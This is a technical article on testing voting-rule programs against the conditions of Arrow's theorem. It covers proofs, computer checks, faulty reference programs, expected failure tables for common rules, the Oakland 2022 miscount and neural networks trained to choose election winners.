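| x, y, z | y, z, x | x above y | y to z | x, y, z | x above z |
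| y, x, z | z, y, x | x above z | y to x | y, x, z | y above z |
| y, z, x | z, x, y | y above z | z to x | y, z, x | y above x |
| z, y, x | x, z, y | y above x | z to y | z, y, x | z above x |
| z, x, y | x, y, z | z above x | x to y | z, x, y | z above y |

The program has now ranked all six ordered pairs as voter 1 does when voter 2 disagrees, printing voter 1's ballot each time. By independence, it does the same in every other profile where the voters disagree on a pair, and by unanimity, it matches voter 1 on pairs where they agree. Voter 1 is therefore a dictator on strict ballots and, by monotonicity, also on ballots where voter 2 declares ties. If the program had put y above x at the start, the same argument with the voters exchanged would make voter 2 the dictator.

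A program that also passes the non-dictatorship test must therefore declare a tie on every pair that the two voters dispute. Suppose voter 1 ranks x, y, z and voter 2 ranks z, x, y. The voters dispute x and z, and also y and z, so the program must declare both pairs tied. Since x and y both tie with z, they must tie with each other. But both voters prefer x to y, so x must also be above y, and no ranking meets both requirements.

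Pairwise majority reaches exactly this point. With two voters, it puts x above y and ties both with z, which is not a ranking.

Borda returns a ranking here, with 3 points for x, 2 for z and 1 for y, so x beats z although the voters disagree about them. If voter 1 changes their ranking to y, x, z, every alternative has 2 points and x ties with z. Neither voter has changed how they rank x against z, so Borda violates independence.

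### More than two voters

Arrow gave his proof for two voters and stated that the result holds for any number. Liang, in *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, sets out a proof for any number of voters, based on one that Ning Neil Yu published in 2012. It starts with every voter preferring x to y and switches the voters to y one at a time. By unanimity, x is above y at the start and below it at the end, so some voter's switch must end x's lead. Liang calls the first such voter *pivotal*. Two runs show that this voter also controls the order of y and z:

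1. The voters before the pivotal voter rank y, z, x, and all the others, including the pivotal voter, rank x, y, z. The program puts x above y, because the pivotal voter has not yet switched, and it puts y above z by unanimity. So x is above z.
2. The pivotal voter ranks y, x, z. The voters before put x last and the voters after put x first, and all of them order y and z as they like. The votes on x and y are the same as just after the pivotal switch, so y is at least level with x. The votes on x and z are the same as in the first run, so x is above z. So y is above z.

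The other voters' views on y and z made no difference, so by independence the group ranks y above z whenever the pivotal voter does. The rest of the proof shows that the same voter is pivotal for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

Under pairwise majority with three voters, voter 2 is pivotal. Suppose in the second run voter 1 ranks z, y, x and voter 3 ranks x, z, y. Majorities then put y above x, x above z and z above y, which is the cycle Condorcet found. Writers often describe Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. According to *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet’s Paradox* (2025), D'Antoni had formally proved the connection only for strict preferences, and the paper extends the proof to preferences with ties.

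A tester whose program has passed all five tests can use the same runs to find the failure the tests missed. Any voter whose switch ends x's lead will do, not only the first, and with 1,000 voters a binary search finds one in about ten runs. The tester then runs the two profiles above, with everyone except the pivotal voter preferring z to y in the second. If the program does not put y above z, it has breached unanimity, independence or transitivity in these runs. If it puts y above z, the pivotal voter has overruled all the others on that pair, and the tester should check whether that voter is a dictator.

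When three voters all rank z last, a plurality program puts x ahead of y by 2 to 1 after the first switch and y ahead by 2 to 1 after the second, so voter 2 is pivotal. In the second profile, each alternative has one first place, so all three tie. The program violates independence because y has lost its lead even though no voter has changed how they rank x against y.

### What independence leaves

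*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) describes a computer check of the case with two voters and three alternatives, with no ties on the ballots or in the result. Each of the 36 possible pairs of ballots can lead to any of six rankings, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, about 10²⁸. The program built rules one pair of ballots at a time and backtracked whenever a partial rule violated unanimity or independence. In less than a second, it found that only two rules satisfy both conditions, one that copies voter 1's ballot and one that copies voter 2's.

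They proved separately that an exception of any larger size would imply one at the smallest size. Suppose a rule for three voters satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. If two of the voters always cast the same ballot, it becomes a rule for two voters, and for at least one choice of that pair it still has no dictator. They reduced the number of alternatives in a similar way, by placing one at the bottom of every ballot and ignoring it in the result. The search found no exception at the smallest size, so there is none at any size.

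They then dropped unanimity and searched for every rule that satisfies independence alone. Only 94 rules do:

| Rules | Number | Test they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one voter's ballot | 2 | Non-dictatorship |
| Reverse one voter's ballot | 2 | Monotonicity |
| Always give the same ranking | 6 | Non-imposition |
| Switch between two rankings that differ in one pair | 84 | Non-imposition |

The 84 rules are easy to count by hand. In each, one alternative always comes first or last, and the votes on the other two decide their order. There are six ways to choose that alternative and its place. Two votes on a pair can combine in four ways, which gives 16 ways to decide the pair's order, but two of those give the same order whatever the votes. That leaves 14, and 6 × 14 = 84. Each of the 94 rules fails at least one of the other tests, so the table is a proof of Arrow's theorem for this case.

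Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, doubt that anyone would have conjectured the general version of this result without a computer. They take the result as evidence that Arrow's theorem depends mostly on independence. It also implies that a program for two voters and three alternatives must be copying or reversing one voter's ballot if it never prints a tie, passes independence on all 36 profiles and prints at least three different rankings.

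Robert Wilson had proved a general theorem of this sort in 1972, without assuming monotonicity or unanimity. As Tanaka states it, a social welfare function that accepts every profile and satisfies independence and non-imposition has either a dictator or a *reverse dictator*, unless it always ties all the alternatives. A reverse dictator is a voter whose strict preferences the social ranking always contradicts.

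The proof uses the earlier fact that a rule of this kind either follows all unanimous votes or reverses them all. If it follows them, it has a dictator by Arrow's theorem. If it reverses them, turning every social ranking upside down gives a new rule that still returns rankings and satisfies independence, but now follows unanimous votes. The new rule therefore has a dictator, who is a reverse dictator under the original rule.

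The rule that always declares a complete tie appears in Wilson's theorem because a tie satisfies his version of non-imposition. A program that always prints a tie would pass all five tests in a script with the same weakness. It never puts x above y, so it can't violate monotonicity, and its result never changes, so it satisfies independence. The result never matches any voter's strict preference, so nobody is a dictator.

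### Computer-checked proofs of the theorem

If a program passes all five tests, the tester might wonder whether the theorem has a gap. Published proofs have had gaps. Blau corrected the 1950 version, and Tobias Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* quotes Routley's verdict that the standard textbook proofs are invalid. Nipkow translated several recent proofs into a form that a computer can check and found unclear steps and missing cases.

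Several proof assistants have checked proofs of Arrow's theorem. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives two proofs in Isabelle, one representing preferences as numbers and the other as strict orders. *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* (Gammie, 2026) develops the theorem separately in Isabelle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Souther, 2021) announces a Lean proof by Souther and Benjamin Davidson and mentions earlier proofs in Mizar and HOL. Liang's proof uses Lean 4, a newer version of Lean.

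Yamamoto, Wang and Galvão de Almeida (2026), in *A full formal representation of Arrow's impossibility theorem*, wrote the proof as a derivation in second-order logic, a standard notation that readers can follow without learning a proof assistant's language. For two voters and three alternatives, they include all 169 profiles, including those with ties. They begin with one profile, in which voter 1 ranks x, y, z and voter 2 ranks x, z, y, and consider every possible social order of y and z. A tie violates transitivity, putting either one above the other leads to a dictator, and leaving them uncompared violates completeness. They then extend the derivation to more voters and alternatives.

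### Five programs with one fault each

Each of these programs fails exactly one test, so no condition follows from the other four. Before trusting the tests on a real program, a tester can check them against these programs. The last column gives the correct results for all 216 strict profiles of three voters over three alternatives.

| Program | Test it should fail | What the test should find |
|---|---|---|
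| Pairwise majority | Admissibility | 12 profiles with a cycle |
| Reverse of voter 1's ballot | Monotonicity | 432 breaches in 1,296 comparisons |
| Borda | Independence | 18 of the 24 groups with more than one result |
| Always x, y, z | Non-imposition | No witness for y above x, z above x or z above y |
| Voter 1's ballot | Non-dictatorship | No witness for voter 1 |

Earlier sections covered the passes of Borda and of the program that copies voter 1's ballot. The passes of the other three are easy to confirm:

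- **Pairwise majority** meets monotonicity and independence, as explained earlier. Unanimous votes put any alternative above any other, and two voters can always outvote the third.
- **The reverse of voter 1's ballot** is always a ranking, and it can be any ranking. The order of x and y depends only on how voter 1 orders them. Voter 1 never gets their way, and neither do the others when they agree with voter 1. Every time voter 1 raises an alternative, it falls in the result, which accounts for the 432 breaches.
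- **The fixed ranking** never changes, so no change of ballots can violate monotonicity or independence. A voter who ranks z, y, x loses on every pair.

Running five tests on five programs should give five failures and 20 passes. If a test passes the program it should fail, it is too weak. If it fails any of the others, it is checking the wrong condition. For example, a monotonicity script that lowers x by mistake, and then checks that x keeps its lead, will pass the program that reverses a ballot and fail the one that copies a ballot. The redraw described earlier, which keeps only the number of voters on each side of a pair, will wrongly fail both programs.

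The majority program should return its table of pairwise comparisons, because sorting the alternatives into a list would make it fail the independence test instead of the admissibility test, as shown earlier.

These faults are large, so the tester also needs a program with a rare fault to check whether the tests would find it. Suppose a program copies voter 1's ballot in every profile but one. When voter 1 ranks x, y, z and both others rank z, y, x, it prints y, x, z. The program passes the non-dictatorship test because a tester would use this profile to check voter 1. It violates monotonicity in only two of the 1,296 comparisons, both of which raise y from this profile, and it violates independence in only one of the 24 groups. A complete run finds both faults, but if the tester draws 300 random comparisons for each of these two tests, there is a 26 percent chance that neither test finds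 a fault and the program passes all five.

In *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument*, Feys and Hansen (2019) define a voter's *force* as the probability that the social ranking is identical to that voter's ballot. Under impartial culture, voter 1's force in this program is 215/216, compared with 102/216 under pairwise majority. They also describe Gil Kalai's result that the more a voting scheme avoids Condorcet's paradox, the more it looks like a dictatorship. If a program passes all five tests, a force close to 1 suggests a near-dictator, while moderate values suggest that the tests missed a cycle or a breach of independence.

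### How false passes arise

Pairwise majority passes every test except admissibility, so it gets five passes whenever the admissibility test is too lenient. The test is too lenient if the script checks only that the program compared every pair, or if it discards profiles that produce an error. It is also too lenient if the script looks only for cycles and the tester runs four voters with strict ballots, because the failures then all involve ties.

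Borda violates only the independence condition, so it passes all five tests whenever the independence test misses that violation. With three voters, ten random redraws miss it about one time in eight. Starting from a real election can be worse, because no redraw reveals the violation if every pairwise contest is won by more than two to one.

Deleting an alternative instead of changing the ballots weakens the test further. If the script deletes one alternative from the ballots and recounts, it detects Borda's failure in one of nine tries with three voters. If it deletes the alternative from the finished ranking without recounting, it compares the ranking with itself, so every program passes.

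If the tests leave out some profiles, they can miss a violation of any of the five conditions. Pairwise majority passes all five tests when three voters cast only ballots that are single-peaked on the same line, and Blau's example passes on its own restricted set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such sets of profiles *Arrow consistent*. These results are correct for elections in which no other ballots can occur, so the report should state the restriction. A program that will receive unrestricted ballots needs to be tested again without it.

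The tester must also run all five tests on the same electorate. Suppose a company's voting program uses pairwise majority weighted by shares. If one shareholder has 51 percent, the program always returns a ranking, because it copies that shareholder's ballot. If three shareholders have 34, 33 and 33 percent, none of them is a dictator, but cycles can occur. A tester who checks admissibility with the first set of shares and non-dictatorship with the second will record five passes, although the program fails one test with each set.

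### When five passes are correct

With two alternatives and at least two voters, pairwise majority passes all five tests. The result is x above y, y above x, or a tie, so there can be no cycle. Independence holds because there is no third alternative. A vote that moves towards x can't hurt x, each alternative can win, and no voter gets their way when all the others oppose them.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that treats voters equally, treats alternatives equally, and breaks a tie in favour of an alternative that gains support. With two alternatives, plurality, Borda and Hare all reduce to majority rule, so correct programs for them should pass all five tests.

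With two alternatives, three voters have only eight strict profiles, so this first check is very quick. The Borda program with reversed points fails monotonicity on these profiles. The plurality program that restarts its tally with each ballot copies the last voter, so it fails non-dictatorship, although it passed with three alternatives. The plurality program whose loop stops one candidate early never puts the second alternative ahead, so it fails non-imposition.

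Ballots that carry more information than a ranking offer another way to avoid the impossibility, as the encyclopedia notes. A correct range voting program, which ranks options by total score, passes all five tests if the independence test keeps each voter's scores for x and y fixed. It fails the independence test if only each voter's order of x and y is fixed. Suppose one voter gives x 5 points and y 4, and another gives x 0 and y 3, so y leads by 7 to 5. If the first voter raises x's score to 9, x leads by 9 to 7, although both voters still rank x and y in the same order as before.

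## Comparing the results with the intended rule

A correct program for three or more alternatives fails at least one of the five tests, so a tester needs to know which failures the intended rule makes unavoidable. Borda violates independence, so if a complete run with two or more voters finds no violation, the program does not implement Borda. A faulty program may also violate independence in the wrong number of groups. With three voters and three alternatives, a correct Borda program gives more than one result in exactly 18 of the 24 independence groups, so a program that does so in 20 has a fault.

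### Expected passes and failures

Pandit and Cutrone list which of 13 voting rules can violate transitivity, unanimity and independence. The table gives their findings for 12 of them. A violation of transitivity appears in the table as a failure of admissibility, because the program then returns no ranking. They did not study monotonicity, so the evidence for that column follows the table.

| Rule | Admissibility | Monotonicity | Independence | Unanimity |
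|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Dowdall | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Copeland | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Ranked Pairs | Pass | Winner version only | Fail | Pass |
| Plurality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Anti-plurality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Minimax | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Coombs | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Baldwin | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
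| Top Two | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hare | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Pairwise majority | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Anti-plurality gives an alternative one point for each ballot that doesn't rank it last. Minimax ranks alternatives by their worst one-to-one defeat, smallest first. Top Two is plurality with a runoff. All 12 rules should also pass non-imposition and non-dictatorship when there are at least two voters.

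Plurality, anti-plurality, Borda and Dowdall are monotonic because they add up points by position. Copeland and Minimax are monotonic because when x rises, its head-to-head results cannot get worse and the results between other candidates stay the same. This argument does not work for Ranked Pairs, because a weaker victory over x can change which other victories the rule accepts. The pref_voting search found no case where rising made a Ranked Pairs winner lose, but it did not check the rest of the ranking, so a violation lower down does not prove that a Ranked Pairs program has a bug.

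The 17-voter election described under monotonicity shows that Hare and Top Two fail that condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Coombs among the rules that fail it. Baldwin also fails in some elections with 11 voters. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z; two rank them y, z, x; four rank them z, x, y; and three rank them y, x, z. The Borda totals are 11 for x, 12 for y and 10 for z, so Baldwin eliminates z, and x beats y 6–5. If the last three voters move x to the top, the totals become 14 for x, 9 for y and 10 for z. Baldwin then eliminates y, and z beats x 6–5.

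A "Fail" in the table means the rule fails at some size of election, not necessarily at every size. For example, Hare agrees with plurality on all 216 strict profiles for three voters, so a correct Hare program passes the full monotonicity test at that size.

The 12 rules produce only six patterns of results, and only Ranked Pairs and pairwise majority each have a pattern that no other rule shares. A Dowdall program delivered in place of a Borda program passes and fails the same tests as a correct Borda program.

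The unanimity column applies to programs that return rankings. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) uses a winner version, in which an alternative must not win if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. Plurality passes this version because ties between losers no longer count. The paper states that all the rules it defines pass, including anti-plurality, but anti-plurality fails. If every voter ranks x first, y second and z third, anti-plurality gives x and y equal scores and both win, although every voter prefers x to y. A tester who relied on the paper's statement would reject a correct anti-plurality program.

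### Telling rules apart by their failure rates

The share of profiles that violate independence can distinguish rules whose rows in the table are identical. In Pandit and Cutrone's simulations with three alternatives, Borda and Dowdall both violated independence in 97.35 percent of profiles with three voters. With four voters, Borda violated it in 73.63 percent and Dowdall in 99.52 percent.

The four-voter rates provide a quick test. If the program uses Borda, there is only about a 5 percent chance that ten random profiles all fail. If it uses Dowdall, only six of the 1,296 profiles pass, so a single random profile that passes is strong evidence against Dowdall.

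Coombs, Baldwin and Copeland have the same rates as Borda for both three and four voters. With ten voters, Copeland's rate is 99.99 percent, while the other three are all at 94.79 percent. Larger elections do little to separate those three. With 10,000 voters and every tally equally likely, the rates are 84.12 percent for Borda, 83.14 for Baldwin and 85.91 for Coombs. A simulation of 10,000 elections has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it barely distinguishes Borda from Baldwin. The monotonicity test separates them better, since Borda never fails it.

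A tester who has stored all the results can learn more from the direction of the failures than from their number. In each group of 27 three-voter profiles with a two-to-one vote on a pair, both Borda and Dowdall rank the majority's choice higher in 23. In the other four, Borda always produces a tie, while Dowdall produces a tie in two and ranks the minority's choice higher in two. The two rules therefore fail at the same rate with three voters, but a program that ranks the minority's choice higher in even one of these profiles cannot be using Borda.

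Published rates can also be wrong. Pandit and Cutrone calculate how often a rule violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. For Copeland with 100 voters, three alternatives and equally likely tallies, their main text gives 85.50 percent, the same figure as for Coombs, while their appendix gives 99.98 percent. The appendix must be right, because it puts Copeland's rate for independence alone at 100 percent in that setting. A tester who compared a correct Copeland program with the main text would wrongly conclude that the program had a bug.

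### CADE-STV: a majority that fills every seat

The five-voter election mentioned earlier shows what is wrong with CADE-STV, the variant of the single transferable vote by which the Conference on Automated Deduction elects its trustees. An alternative needs three of the five votes to win a seat:

| Ballots | Vote for seat 1 | Vote for seat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters: x, y, w | x | y |
| 1 voter: w, z | w | w |
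| 1 voter: z, w | z | z |
| Elected | x, with 3 votes | y, with 3 votes |

The same three ballots fill both seats. The usual single transferable vote would set aside the ballots used to elect x and then elect either w or z. CADE-STV also brings back any eliminated candidates.

Beckert and colleagues wrote a property for this case, which requires "enough votes for each elected alternative". It must be possible to give each winner a separate group of ballots, exactly as many as the quota, that all list that winner somewhere. With a quota of two, x and w satisfy the property, because two of the first three ballots can form the group for x and the last two can form the group for w. The winners x and y do not satisfy it, because they would need four ballots that list x or y, and only three do.

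Beckert and colleagues applied the property with the scheme's own quota of three, which two winners cannot both meet with only five ballots. A failure at that quota shows that a majority quota is incompatible with proportional representation when there are two seats. A quota of two is more informative, because the pair x and w passes and the pair x and y fails.

The tests used randomly generated profiles and every profile of the smallest sizes. A Python program counted each election, and the solver Z3 searched for a valid way to sort the ballots. A check took a few seconds for up to about 30 ballots and 30 alternatives. Z3 worked directly from the logical formula, so checking the property required no separate program.

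Arrow's conditions would not have exposed the problem, because none of the five concerns whether a minority gets a seat. With one seat, CADE-STV elects the same winner as Hare. With more seats, a tester could treat the order of election as a ranking, but no voter would be a dictator, because four voters who agree always outvote the fifth. The fault is in the rule, so a program that carried out CADE-STV perfectly would have the same problem.

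### The wrong winner in Oakland

In November 2022, voters in Oakland, California, elected a school director by ranked ballots under the Hare rule. Officials certified Nick Resnick as the winner, although Mike Hutchinson wins under a correct count. This election appeared earlier among the American monotonicity failures.

The official account is the Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally*. If a voter leaves the first column blank, the tally system should move the next choice up at once. The county had configured it to suspend such ballots instead, which kept 235 of them out of the first round. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, gives the totals:

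| | Setting used | Correct setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson, first places | 8,112 | 8,227 |
| Manigo, first places | 8,153 | 8,190 |
| Eliminated | Hutchinson | Manigo |
| Final count | Resnick beats Manigo, 12,352 to 11,753 | Hutchinson beats Resnick |

The suspended ballots came back into the count only after Hutchinson had been eliminated in the first round. The registrar reran the other ranked-choice contests, and no other outcome changed.

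None of the five tests would have shown this fault on complete ballots, because the setting has no effect unless a voter skips a column. Testing with the real ballots would not have helped either. McCune shows that monotonicity fails under both settings. In the correct count, Hutchinson would lose if 2,000 voters who ranked Resnick, Hutchinson, Manigo moved Hutchinson to the top. In the wrong count, Resnick would lose if 42 voters who ranked Manigo, Resnick, Hutchinson moved Resnick to the top. A Hare program should fail the monotonicity test, so neither failure would reveal the wrong setting.

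The wrong count looks better by one measure. In the correct count, 40 voters could have made Resnick win by ranking him lower, but no such change was possible in the wrong count. McCune remarks that the mishandling perhaps produced data "more palatable from a social choice perspective". A tester who chose between the two counts by which had fewer paradoxes could have chosen the wrong one.

The admissibility test could have caught the fault if its generator left columns blank. Suppose two voters rank x, y, z and one ranks z, y, x. Two more leave the first column blank, put y in the second and put x in the third, which amounts to the ranking y, x, z. A correct program counts two first places each for x and y and one for z, removes z, and elects y by 3 to 2. With Oakland's setting, the first round is x 2, z 1 and y 0, so the program removes y, and x beats z by 4 to 1. If the last two voters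 start in the first column instead, y wins under both settings. The program with Oakland's setting returns two different results for the same profile, so it fails the admissibility test. A test script that always prints rankings from the first column would not find this fault.

FairVote, a group that promotes ranked-choice voting, found the error by running the county's ballot records through its own software, as its researchers describe on Election Law Blog. The Alameda Post's *County Supervisors Tighten Election Procedures* reports that the registrar's office had changed the settings by mistake while preparing for the election. The program followed its settings, so proving it correct would not have prevented the error. Tests therefore have to run on the installed system with the settings for the coming election. The manual for RCTab, another program that counts ranked-choice ballots, includes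 acceptance tests that check the configuration and calls for them on every new installation.

### Checks to add to the five tests

#### Elections worked by hand

A tester can work out a few small elections on paper from the definition of the intended rule and compare the program's rankings with them. The most useful elections are those on which similar rules disagree. Two elections with seven ballots in all distinguish Borda from the other 11 rules in the table of expected results:

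| Rule | One voter x, y, z; one voter z, y, x | Three voters x, y, z; two voters y, z, x |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | All tied | y, x, z |
| Anti-plurality | y, then x and z tied | y, x, z |
| Coombs | y, then x and z tied | x, y, z |
| Plurality, Dowdall, Top Two, Hare | x and z tied, then y | x, y, z |
| Baldwin, Copeland, Minimax, pairwise majority | All tied | x, y, z |
| Ranked Pairs | Depends on how it treats ties | x, y, z |

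The two-voter election distinguishes Borda from every other rule that scores by position, because all three alternatives tie only if second place is worth exactly the average of first and last place.

Kirsten and Cailloux provide patterns for larger elections. They use four conditions that only Borda satisfies together, and they define two kinds of profile for this purpose. In an *elementary* profile, two voters agree on which alternatives form the top group but rank the alternatives within each group in opposite orders. Borda elects the whole top group. For example, x and y tie for first if one voter ranks x, y, z, w and the other ranks y, x, w, z. In a *cyclic* profile, there are as many voters as alternatives, and each voter starts at a different point of the same cycle. Borda ties all the alternatives. A tester can write such elections for ten alternatives as easily as for three and know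 the winners in advance.

#### A second program

Someone who has not seen the first program can write another from the same description of the rule, and the tester can run both on the same profiles. A single disagreement shows that one of them is wrong or that the description is ambiguous. Comparing outputs this way takes far fewer runs than comparing failure rates. Borda and Dowdall return different rankings on 54 of the 216 strict profiles for three voters, so 11 random profiles will include at least one of those 54 about 96 percent of the time.

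Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence, because both programmers may have misread the rule in the same way. Two correct programs can also disagree if the rule's description leaves something open. McCune counted the Oakland ballots under Borda, treating incomplete ballots in two ways. The pessimistic version gives unlisted candidates no points, while the optimistic version gives each of them the points for the first unused place. With only the three main candidates, Resnick wins under the pessimistic version and Hutchinson under the optimistic one. With write-in candidates included, Hutchinson wins under both.

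These ballots are good test data because many rules disagree on them. Plurality elects Resnick and Hare elects Hutchinson. Top Two elects Resnick, but only because of the write-ins. With them in the count, Hutchinson finishes the first round 29 votes behind Manigo and misses the runoff. Hare eliminates the write-ins first, and their transferred votes put Hutchinson ahead of Manigo. Pairwise majority produces a cycle in which Hutchinson beats Resnick, Resnick beats Manigo, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322.

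#### The legal text

When a law or a set of bylaws defines the rule, the tester should compare the program with that text rather than a summary. Horowitz's Alaska project did this clause by clause with a proof assistant. Beckert and colleagues mention an earlier project in which Dawson and others (2015) translated the legal text of a complex voting rule into logic and proved that a counting program matched it.

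It takes less work to write a small test election for each sentence of the text. In Oakland, even the county's public description would have been enough to write one. Alameda County's *Ranked Choice Voting Results* (2022) explains that the round 1 totals include lower choices moved up when a voter skipped the first choice. The five-ballot election with blank columns tests this sentence.

If two counts treat some ballots differently, the tester also needs to know whether the difference could change the outcome. Beckert and colleagues define the *margin* of an election as the smallest number of misfiled votes that would change its outcome. They compute it by using a bounded model checker to test whether changing at most k votes can alter the result, and adjusting k to find the smallest such number. The margin was 634 ballots for the 2005 state election in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany, but only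 10 for the 135 district seats in the 2015 Danish parliamentary election. In Oakland, 41 votes separated the bottom two candidates in the wrong count, and the program had held back 235 ballots.

### Neural networks trained to pick winners

Some voting programs, such as neural networks trained on example elections to pick winners, have no written rule from which to work out the right answer. Two studies measured how often such networks violate the conditions of social choice theory.

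Hornischer and Terzopoulou first trained networks to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland in elections with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives. Because the intended rule was known, they could compare each network's accuracy with how often it met the conditions. For each condition, they drew 400 profiles to which it applied and reported the share on which the network met it. To check equal treatment of alternatives on a profile, they renamed the alternatives in 50 random ways and required the winners to change names accordingly. They checked equal treatment of voters with 50 random reorderings of the ballots. For independence, they took each pair of a winner and a loser, reshuffled the ballots while keeping every voter's order of the two, and required the loser not to win.

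The networks were accurate but did not treat alternatives equally. One that imitated plurality picked the wrong set of winners in only 4.6 percent of elections, but it violated equal treatment of alternatives, which plurality always satisfies, on 19.5 percent of profiles. Two of the three types of network also depended heavily on the order of the ballots. The third averages the ballots before processing them, so their order cannot affect the result.

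The gap between the 4.6 percent error rate and the 19.5 percent failure rate on equal treatment is smaller than it looks, because the accuracy check requires one right answer per profile while the equal treatment check requires consistent answers across 50 renamed copies. If errors occurred independently on 4.6 percent of copies, fewer than 10 percent of profiles would pass the equal treatment check. About 80 percent passed, so the errors must cluster on particular profiles. Training on renamed copies of the elections did not reliably reduce these errors.

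Hornischer and Terzopoulou then stopped training networks by imitation and trained them directly on the conditions, penalizing each breach. The best network is built to treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally. The scores below compare it with three known rules, giving the percentage of profiles on which each meets a given condition. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other alternative one to one.

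| | Elects the Condorcet winner | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 96.8 | 41.2 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 43.0 |
| Borda | 95.5 | 37.2 |
| Plurality | 80.2 | 28.5 |

The network does about as well as the best known rules, but it chose different winners from each rule in at least 9 percent of elections. The independence scores overstate how well all four do when there are three or more alternatives. The elections had between one and five alternatives, chosen at random. A majority winner cannot violate independence when there are only two, and roughly a quarter of the profiles that counted had two alternatives. Plurality, which scored 28.5 percent, therefore rarely satisfied independence in the larger elections. Hornischer and Terzopoulou did not test monotonicity.

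Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, studied rules that elect committees. They trained a network on the committees that violate the fewest of 13 conditions, which they found by trying every possible committee. Their measure, the *axiom violation rate*, is the average share of conditions that a result violates. Here are the rates for seven alternatives:

| Method | Axiom violation rate |
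|---|---|
| Best possible committee | 0.009 |
| Network | 0.017 |
| Borda | 0.021 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.048 |
| Random committee | 0.237 |

The network commits about 22 violations per 100 elections, compared with 27 for Borda and 308 for a random choice. The average weights every condition equally and hides differences between them. The network is much better than Borda at including Condorcet winners, with a violation rate of 0.015 against 0.125. But it violates *local stability*, a condition on fair representation, in 9.2 percent of elections, compared with 0.1 percent for the single transferable vote.

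The rate covers only conditions that a tester can check using one profile and its result. It excludes independence and monotonicity, so a low rate does not show how the network responds when voters change their ballots. The rate also depends on the elections used in training. On real ballots from the PrefLib collection, the network's rate was 0.102, compared with 0.303 for a random committee.
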